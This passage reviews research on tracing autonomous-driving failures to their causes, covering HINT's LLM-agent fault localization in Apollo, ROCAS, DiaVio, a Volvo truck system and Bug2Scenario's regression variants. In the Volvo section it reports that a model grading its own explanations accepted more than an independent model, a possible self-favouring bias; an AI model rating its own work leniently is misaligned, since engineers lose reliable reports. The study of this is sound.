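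A confirmed prediction also leaves some doubt about the cause. IMF can identify the cause more easily than AutoSimTest or York's framework because its hypotheses start from particular lines of code. But confirming the cause still requires changing only the suspected factor. For the home-altitude flaw, a developer could make PX4 recalculate the target whenever the home altitude changes, then repeat the same flight. Liang and colleagues don't report such repairs, so the link between each failure and its code depends on the experts' interpretation. HINT, the system in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), also checks hypotheses, but it starts from a failed drive and works back to the code.

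## HINT: tracing a failed driving simulation to faulty code

When a simulated car crashes, an engineer can see what it hit but usually not which part of the software caused the crash. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, works in stages, as most such systems do. Perception detects objects in the sensor data, prediction estimates how they will move, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns these into steering and braking. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so an error in one can cause errors in later ones, as may have happened when the drone tried to fly through undetected foliage.

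### A car that wouldn't overtake

In one Apollo bug, which a developer fixed in 2017, the car came up behind another car that was hardly moving and stayed there, even though it had enough room to pass. Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other car would get in the way, and the planner responded reasonably to that prediction. The symptom was misleading because the planner decides whether to overtake, which makes it the obvious place to look for the bug.

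Apollo's prediction module lists the paths that a nearby car might take and then filters them. The filter was supposed to remove lane changes close to Apollo's own car, since expecting them everywhere would make the car too cautious. The faulty version removed every path within a certain distance, including those in which the other car kept its lane. Later steps then picked a wrong path from the incomplete list. The fix added a condition so that the filter removes only lane changes to the left or right.

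This drive would have passed a collision check, and the faulty code ran without an error message. An engineer who suspected the prediction module would still have had to search more than 29,000 lines. HINT, which Zheng, Li and colleagues present in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, uses LLM agents to search for such code. It needs a recording of the failed run, the simulated scenario, the design documents and the source code.

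### From the violation to the module

HINT's first phase looks for the faulty module. It begins by working out when the failure happened, using a monitor for signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time. The monitor calculates a "robustness" value, which is negative while the car violates the rule, like the measure g in York's framework. If the car must always stay at least 2 metres from other vehicles, the robustness is its distance minus 2:

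| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance (m) | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Robustness | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −1.1 | 0.5 |

In this made-up example, the violation interval includes seconds 2 and 3. A rule for overtaking would require the car to eventually get ahead of another car, and the rule's robustness would be the car's best position relative to the other car. If the car never gets closer than 8 metres behind, the robustness is −8.

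The interval shows when the failure became visible, but the mistake often happened earlier. In HINT's benchmark, the delay is up to five seconds, and Zheng and colleagues did not test longer delays.

Next, a program draws the vehicles' paths on a map, and an LLM that can read images uses the drawing and the measurements to describe the scene. Another LLM agent proposes hypotheses about which module went wrong. For each hypothesis, it picks a prepared check, called a "Skill", that examines the recording. The check tests whether the module's output follows from its input, fits what later modules did, and makes sense on the map.

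In the overtaking example, the planner should pass such a check because staying behind was reasonable given the prediction, but the prediction should fail because the other car hardly moved. An LLM then decides whether each inconsistency is the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, a reaction to one, or irrelevant. HINT drops the hypotheses that the recording contradicts and refines the others until it can identify the module at fault.

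### Comparing the documents with the code

The second phase searches inside that module. Apollo runs different components when it follows a lane and when it crosses an intersection, so HINT first lists the tasks that were relevant in the failed run. For each task, one LLM agent reads only the design documents and describes what the task should do, while another reads only the code and describes what the code does. Both fill in the same four fields: the goal, the conditions under which the task applies, the safety constraints and the assumptions.

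Separating the agents is sensible because an LLM that sees both texts can easily assume the code does what was intended. For the faulty filter, one agent might write "remove nearby lane changes" and the other "remove all nearby paths".

HINT then gives each task a suspicion score,

S = p₀ + (V − p₀) × R₁ × R₂

where V is the size of the mismatch, R₁ is the reliability of the evidence from the documents, and R₂ is the share of the relevant code that the agent managed to analyse. The starting value p₀ is 1 divided by the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, a mismatch of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.72 = 0.66. If the documents hardly mention the task and R₁ is only 0.2, the score falls to 0.20. HINT discards tasks below 0.3, so it can lose a serious bug in a badly documented part of the code.

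When the documents leave gaps, the agent infers what the task was probably meant to do, partly from the failure itself. HINT assigns a lower reliability in such cases, but it still judges the code partly against an LLM's guess. Some of the hypotheses that Impossible Mission Finder tests on drones are also partly guesses by an LLM.

### Seven real bugs out of nine

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 failures in Apollo. They created 63 of them by inserting faults, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety check. The other nine are real bugs from Apollo's history, which they reintroduced by replacing a current function with an older version. They kept a case only if the current version passed the test and the faulty version failed it, which makes the true location of each fault unusually certain.

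The main measure, Class@5, is the share of cases in which the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related data and functions) is among the first five suggestions. Function@10 is the share in which the faulty function is among the first ten. The table compares HINT with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, when each starts from the failure without knowing which module is faulty.

| System | Inserted faults, Class@5 | Inserted faults, Function@10 | Real bugs, Class@5 | Real bugs, Function@10 |
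| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 28.6% | 25.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Code with HINT's Skills | 55.6% | 63.5% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| HINT | 66.7% | 81.0% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

HINT found seven of the nine real bugs (77.8%), and Claude Code found five. With so few bugs, HINT's true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97% (at 95% confidence), and its lead of two bugs could be luck. The inserted faults are better evidence that HINT is ahead, since it found 42 of 63 and Claude Code found 18. But Claude Code found 35 once it had the Skills, so the prepared checks may account for most of that difference.

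HINT's first suggestion is much less dependable. It was correct for four of the nine real bugs according to one table in the paper and for two according to another, although both tables appear to cover the same system.

The ablations (tests with one part removed) suggest that the rest of the design matters too. Without the scene description, HINT named the correct module for three real bugs instead of eight, and half of the diagnoses timed out. Given the correct module, the second phase ranked the faulty class in its top five suggestions for eight bugs. That number fell to two when HINT used a general map of the code instead of the tasks relevant to the run, and to three when one LLM read the documents and code together. These drops are probably more than chance, even with only nine bugs.

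HINT mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Claude Code in the comparison. HINT also reached seven of nine with GPT-5.4, and six with two other models. It's unclear how much of HINT's lead would remain with current models, which are better at searching large codebases unaided.

An engineer who receives the five classes still has to work out which one is faulty, find the mistake, fix it and rerun the scenario. For two of the nine bugs, the list would not have led the engineer to the fault. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible for a failure. The benchmark contains no perception faults, so it doesn't show whether HINT works when the car fails to detect an object.

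### ROCAS: changing the scene and the settings

HINT never reruns the failed drive, while an earlier system, ROCAS, relies mostly on reruns. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that stops without warning in a roundabout. The car runs LAV, the driving software that won the 2021 CARLA challenge.

ROCAS replays the accident in a simulator and changes the surroundings as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. In this case, removing a red truck ahead was enough. ROCAS then compares the messages between modules in the two runs to find the module that first behaved differently. It brings the truck back and changes that module's settings until the car drives on. The car must also drive almost the same way as it originally did before the accident, because otherwise a setting that kept the car parked would count as a solution.

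LAV brakes when a neural network outputs a probability above 0.1 that the car should brake. The red truck looked enough like a red traffic light to raise this probability to about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car drive through the roundabout, but raising the speed limit made no difference.

This is direct causal evidence, since the stop disappeared when only the truck or only the threshold changed. But the defect could just as well be in the network, which confused a truck with a traffic light, as in the threshold. In another accident, in which LAV obeyed the wrong traffic light, ROCAS had to raise the same threshold to 0.9. A car with that setting might drive through a real red light whenever the network was only 80% sure. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs and found higher success rates, but those runs may have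 included few red lights that the car needed to obey. They say that ROCAS can help tune a setting but not fix it, and that a person has to interpret the result.

In tests on 144 accidents of 12 types, ROCAS found a responsible setting for 10 types. The other two types involved missing features, such as a way to avoid being hit from behind, which no setting could supply. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and ROCAS found nothing within 12 hours when it did not first narrow the search to one module.

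*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) also uses counterfactual simulation, but to find the module and the individual message responsible for a violation. On a benchmark of real bugs, the tool identified both correctly every time.

### DiaVio: deciding who caused the crash

Before looking for a bug, an engineer would want to know whether the driving software was at fault. *DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that generated 1,109 crashes in simulation, all of them the fault of other vehicles. DiaVio uses an LLM trained on official reports of crashes involving human drivers, which record who was responsible. A program describes each simulated crash in the same format, including the road, the traffic lights and what each vehicle did, and the LLM then identifies the responsible vehicle and the type of collision.

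Two scenario generators produced 211 crashes, and people attributed only 50 of them to the tested software. DiaVio identified all 50 but also wrongly attributed 13 others to the software, in which another car had cut in too closely. Its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 76% for always attributing the crash to the other vehicle. DiaVio took two hours to classify the crashes, while two of the researchers took three days.

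DiaVio is therefore useful for sorting generated crashes before debugging. It assesses responsibility on the road but gives no information about modules or code. The LLM also infers this responsibility from similar human crashes, without checking whether different behaviour would have prevented the collision.

### One recording from a mining truck

Engineers often can't replay a failure outside the laboratory. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Volvo's driverless haulage trucks that works from a short incident ticket and a single recording of several gigabytes, with access to the source code.

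Conventional programs first select the relevant data, and an LLM condenses it into a timeline. Several LLM agents then use different established methods, such as fault trees, to look for causes. Each agent must state any evidence against its explanation. Explanations that several agents reach independently rank higher. If the ticket suggests a cause, only one agent sees that suggestion, because early versions of the system tended to adopt the reporter's theory.

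In one incident, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a forbidden drop. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so the brief excess switched the search off. A single LLM agent followed the reporter's theory and missed this cause. One of the separate agents found it, but the system ranked its explanation third because no other agent had reached it.

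Seegers and colleagues tested HINT on 12 past incidents. Its top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. HINT cost $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent, but this is still far less than the cost of an engineer's time.

Two engineers who knew the actual fixes also judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, the other in only four. In three cases the system pointed to a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. HINT's evaluation scored only locations, so a correct class in its top five could also come with a wrong explanation, which might lead a developer to make the wrong repair.

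| System | Needs | Returns | Evidence for the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROCAS | A replayable accident and adjustable settings | An object and a setting | The accident disappears when either one changes |
| DiaVio | Details of a simulated crash | The responsible vehicle and the crash type | Similarity to crashes that people have judged |
| HINT | Recording, scenario, documents and code | A ranked list of classes and functions | Contradictions in the recording and between documents and code |
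| Volvo's system | Ticket, recording and code | Ranked explanations with code locations | Fit with the recording and agreement between agents |

Only ROCAS tests its answer by intervening. HINT could do the same in simulation by correcting the suspected function and repeating the drive. The benchmark already uses this kind of comparison to establish the right answers, but HINT doesn't use it to check its own answers. Seegers and colleagues want to generate simulated scenarios that test each explanation, which would also help when nobody can repeat the original incident.

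### Fifteen studies in ten years

Researchers have paid much less attention to debugging than to finding failures. For *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Shaw, Pennada and colleagues screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 search results from January 2015 to February 2025 and kept 15 studies. By comparison, Wan and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 30 papers on testing in leading conferences and journals within four years. The gap is only approximate because the two counts follow different rules and the 15 studies don't include DiaVio. Interest in debugging seems to be growing, since six of the 15 studies date from 2024 or 2025.

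Shaw and colleagues describe several recurring obstacles besides errors that travel between modules. Different causes can produce the same outcome, as with the car that turns left into the path of a van. A common method for debugging ordinary software compares the code that runs in failed and successful tests, but it reveals little in driving software, where most modules run in every test. HINT's narrower list of tasks is one response to that problem.

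Flaky simulations are another obstacle, because an accident that disappears after ROCAS changes a setting may simply not have happened that time.

Another difficulty is that repairs often affect more than one place in the code. Shaw and colleagues cite a study of Apollo and Autoware in which fixing an implementation error changed 104 lines of code on average. They found no tool that could automatically identify the lines responsible for a failure. HINT, published six months later, narrows the search to functions. For the real bugs, its benchmark replaces one function at a time, so it is probably easier than debugging a failure whose repair extends across several files.

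## Bug2Scenario: varying a failure while keeping its cause

After engineers fix a defect, they still have to check that the fix works. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its robotaxis in Georgia didn't properly stop for a school bus. Waymo identified a software problem that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, and it updated the software on 17 November. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 recall was effective. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over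 School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The later incidents could mean that the old defect remained in some situations, or that a different defect had the same effect. Engineers look for such problems with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to the software. Repeating the original scenario is a weak test because a fix may work only on that street and in that weather, so engineers need many variants of the old failure.

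A variant that fails for another reason is misleading, because it keeps failing after a successful fix. A variant that never triggers the old defect passes both before and after the fix, so it makes the fix look better tested than it is. Useless variants also take time to run, and *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) notes that running a full set of regression tests can already be too expensive.

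*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates variants of a known failure that are meant to have the same cause. SERA also extracts failure patterns, but uses them to choose training clips.

### One symptom, several causes

Bug2Scenario starts from failures found by the fuzzer DriveFuzz (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022). DriveFuzz alters driving scenarios in CARLA and checks for collisions, traffic violations and cars that stand still for more than a minute without a good reason. It found 34 bugs in two driving systems and in CARLA itself.

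The collision check contributed to finding 76% of these bugs, so the label "collision" does little to identify the cause. In one bug, the driving software Autoware overlooks small objects on the road. In another, it detects a vehicle that cuts in, but its planner ignores the vehicle. One bug can also have several symptoms. After a planner in CARLA's own driving system missed a waypoint, it couldn't work out a new route, so the car collided in some scenarios and left its lane in others.

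A recurring symptom therefore doesn't show that a variant has kept the cause. Cao and colleagues give the example of case 098, in which the car hit another road user that was in the way of its planned route. When they told an LLM only that the failure was a collision, it generated a scenario in which the car ran a red light. When the LLM also had a description of the cause, the new scenario kept both the conflict with the route and the collision. Even if the LLM had produced a collision without that description, the car might have hit something else for an unrelated reason.

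### From a failure record to new scenarios

Bug2Scenario stores each original failure, or "seed", as a record with four parts:

F = ⟨T, O, Tr, E⟩

T is the scenario, including the map, the car's mission, the other actors, puddles and weather. O is the oracle's result, which can be a collision, a red-light violation, a lane invasion or a stuck car. Tr is the trace, and E is any evidence of the cause from logs, manual inspection or an LLM's explanation. For case 098, the record covers the moments around the collision, including the car's speed and braking, nearby objects and the planned route.

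An LLM uses this record to explain the failure and state what remains uncertain. The system turns the explanation into a "root-cause pattern" with four kinds of content:

| Content | Example for a collision |
| --- | --- |
| Who and what was involved | The ego vehicle, another vehicle and a stretch of road |
| How they interacted | The other vehicle partly blocked the route, and the ego vehicle didn't slow down in time |
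| The symptom | A collision |
| What every variant must keep | An actor near the route, and a mission that passes through the conflict area |

The LLM then proposes variations in general terms, such as heavier rain or a slower vehicle in the same conflict, without writing coordinates. Conventional code converts each proposal into a DriveFuzz file and rejects it if a required field is missing. Further checks ensure that the actors are on a valid part of the road and don't overlap the ego vehicle, and that the mission still passes through the relevant area. DriveFuzz then runs the scenario in CARLA with Autoware driving.

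The outcomes range from an invalid scenario to a strictly preserved cause. These are made-up examples for a car that hits a vehicle blocking its route:

| Outcome | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Invalid | The simulator can't place the other vehicle |
| No failure | The car drives around the vehicle |
| Different failure | The car runs a red light before it gets there |
| Partial or boundary case | The car brakes late for the vehicle and stops just short of it |
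| Strictly preserved | The car hits the vehicle in the same kind of conflict, and the video or trace clearly shows this |

The boundary cases help an engineer learn how far the failure extends, but they may not work as regression tests, because a regression test should fail on the old software.

### Why the LLM doesn't grade its own variants

Cao and colleagues use LLMs to propose causes and variations, but people do the final grading by reviewing the videos and traces. An LLM's explanation can be incomplete or rely too heavily on the failure label. If the same LLM also graded the results, it could easily accept a variant because the variant fit its mistaken explanation. Agrawal and colleagues recommend a similar division for drone tests, where LLMs suggest causes and regression tests but don't issue verdicts.

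In Seegers and colleagues' study of Volvo's trucks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote explanations for 12 incidents and later graded them without being told how the system had ranked them. It accepted an explanation in nine cases, the same nine as the more lenient of the two engineers. GPT-5.6 Terra, which hadn't written the explanations, accepted one in only five. Twelve incidents are too few to prove that Claude favoured its own work, but the difference is a good reason not to rely on an LLM's approval alone.

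### Sixty-five variants instead of fifty-three

For the main experiment, Cao and colleagues ran DriveFuzz 1,000 times and got 169 failures. A manual check found that 13 had symptoms that differed from DriveFuzz's records, and another 19 were uncertain. They chose 30 failures as seeds, deliberately including more of the rare types.

Six LLMs each wrote two variants per seed, one with the root-cause pattern and one without it, giving 180 variants per method. Without the pattern, the LLMs received only a summary of the scenario and the symptom. Both methods used the same conversion rules and simulator.

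| Result | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid scenario file | 180 | 180 |
| Any failure detected by the oracles | 94 | 87 |
| Cause strictly preserved | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
| Strictly preserved, partial or boundary case | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |

The pattern raised strict preservation by 6.7 percentage points, or one extra good variant for every 15 generated. This difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.104). The broader measure rose by 10.6 points, which is significant (p = 0.011).

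Cao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which one method succeeded and the other failed. The reported p-values correspond to 29 such pairs in favour of the pattern and 17 against it for strict preservation, and to 35 in favour and 16 against for the broader measure. The test treats all 180 pairs as independent, but they come from only 30 seeds, and a pattern that suits one seed may help several LLMs at once. The p-values therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

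The significant result is the less useful one for regression testing. The broader measure includes 99 variants, but the oracles detected a failure in only 94, so at least five of the 99 triggered no oracle.

These figures are still useful because they directly measure what failure analysis adds to scenario generation, a comparison most of the earlier systems lacked. The benefit appears modest, and it may not come from the causal explanation, since the pattern also supplied details of the critical moments and rules about what to keep. An instruction to leave an actor near the route, for example, could help an LLM that wasn't told why the car crashed. A third group of variants, written with these details and rules but without the causal explanation, would separate the two effects.

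### Where the pattern helped

The pattern helped some LLMs more than others. Each number below is out of 30 variants.

| LLM | Strict, with pattern | Strict, without | Broader measure, with pattern | Broader measure, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 11 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
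| GPT-4o | 13 | 9 | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 13 |

GPT-5.1 gained the most, mainly because it did so badly without the pattern. With only 30 variants per cell, most of the differences between LLMs could be due to chance. There is no sign that the newest of these models was best at the task. All six date from February 2026 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to current models.

The type of failure mattered more. With the pattern, the LLMs strictly preserved the cause in 62.5% of variants when the seed had one symptom, 25.0% when it had two and 5.6% when it had three. Part of this drop is expected, because a variant has more to reproduce when the seed has several symptoms, such as a car leaving its lane, running a red light and then crashing.

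Results were particularly weak for seeds involving a collision. Only 8 of 72 variants generated with the pattern strictly preserved the cause, compared with 11 of 72 generated without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but case 098 is clearly not typical of what the pattern achieves.

### Feedback on nine difficult failures

For nine of the 30 seeds, none of the six LLMs strictly preserved the cause at the first attempt. Cao and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the original records and patterns for these seeds, along with the earlier attempts and their grades, and asked it to try again. They removed a seed from the experiment once it had one strictly preserved variant.

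| Round | Seeds remaining | New variants | Strictly preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

The three successes came from 132 new variants. No comparison group made the same number of attempts without feedback, so it is impossible to tell whether the feedback helped. If each fresh attempt had a 2% chance of success without feedback, 132 attempts would still produce two or three successes on average.

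The evidence for some seeds was contradictory from the start. Case 094 is labeled as a collision, lane invasion and stuck, but the record of its run confirms only the collision. Giving the LLM a longer history of failed attempts doesn't resolve that contradiction. Cao and colleagues suggest first finding out whether a variant failed because of a problem with its cause or because the simulator couldn't place an actor, and then correcting only that problem.

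### What could explain the small gain

The manual grading may distort the comparison. Two doctoral students took part, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed or whether they knew which method had produced each variant. In the Volvo study, the two engineers' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Their task was different, but judging whether two crashes have the same cause is probably no easier.

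The graders also compared each variant with the root-cause pattern, which gave an advantage to the LLMs that had seen it. If the pattern for a seed was wrong, a variant written without it might reproduce the true cause and still get a bad grade. This would make the pattern look more helpful than it is.

Many runs also left incomplete evidence. Bug2Scenario generated 360 variants in all, including a second set that wasn't part of the comparison, but only 197 runs produced a full recording of the messages between the software's modules. In 143 runs, the files were incomplete and no oracle detected a failure. Only 19 runs clearly reached their goal without a failure.

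The true benefit could be larger, because in a flaky simulation a variant with the right cause may pass by chance. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), actors in repeated CARLA runs strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path under certain conditions. One of the Autoware bugs that Kim and colleagues found appears only if an obstacle stands within a particular 66-centimetre range, so a deviation of 59 centimetres could easily determine whether the bug appears.

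Cao and colleagues don't report rerunning the unchanged seeds, so it is unclear how high the preservation rate could be. A rate of 36.1% would be rather good if the original failures recur in only half of those reruns, but poor if they recur almost every time.

Problems with placing actors seem less important, at least where the simulator reported them. Ten of the 360 runs failed because an actor couldn't be placed, and another ten froze. However, *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place. A run might therefore lack the vehicle the car was supposed to hit, and look like a scenario that failed to preserve the cause.

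Most seriously, some of the causes may be wrong. An LLM helped to write them, and nobody tested them by changing the suspected factor and running the seed again. If a pattern is wrong, the LLM will preserve details that don't matter and may vary the one that does. The patterns also describe events on the road, whereas HINT looks for defects in the code. As with the car that turned left into the path of a van, a perception fault and a planning fault could match the same pattern, and repairing the planner would then fix only some of the variants.

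### Testing the cause before varying it

Simulation can test which parts of a scene matter before an LLM varies the rest. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech et al., 2026) does this by removing obstacles from a track on which a simulated car has crashed. In its example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Engineers can keep these three and vary everything else, which the paper calls "failure amplification".

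But obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause the crash, so removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it. An engineer who tried this might wrongly conclude that obstacle 3 was irrelevant. The crash disappears when both 1 and 3 are removed. Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when another factor can take its place.

Such tests need many runs. With 15 to 19 obstacles, finding a set whose removal prevented the crash took an average of 52 to 2,305 simulations, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. Testing three suspected factors, as in the AutonomyLens example, needs only 80 runs, but these would still take about 17 hours at 13 minutes per run, the average in the causal inference study of CARLA.

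*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) presents a way to shorten failed tests with fewer repeated runs. The method removes parts of a failed test and reruns it to check whether the same kind of failure still occurs, but it postpones most of the reruns until a shorter test looks promising. In experiments with a lift system and a mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Bug2Scenario could start from a seed shortened in this way, which would give the LLM fewer irrelevant details to mistake for the cause.

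The final check would be to use the variants as intended, by running them after a software update. Cao and colleagues suggest this but don't report doing it. Researchers could repair a known defect and run each variant several times on the old and new versions. Variants with the same cause should fail before the repair and pass afterwards, and those that still fail probably have another cause. HINT's benchmark already contains faulty and corrected versions of Apollo. With a similar set for Autoware, researchers could run this test on variants generated with and without the root-cause pattern, and nobody would have to judge a video.
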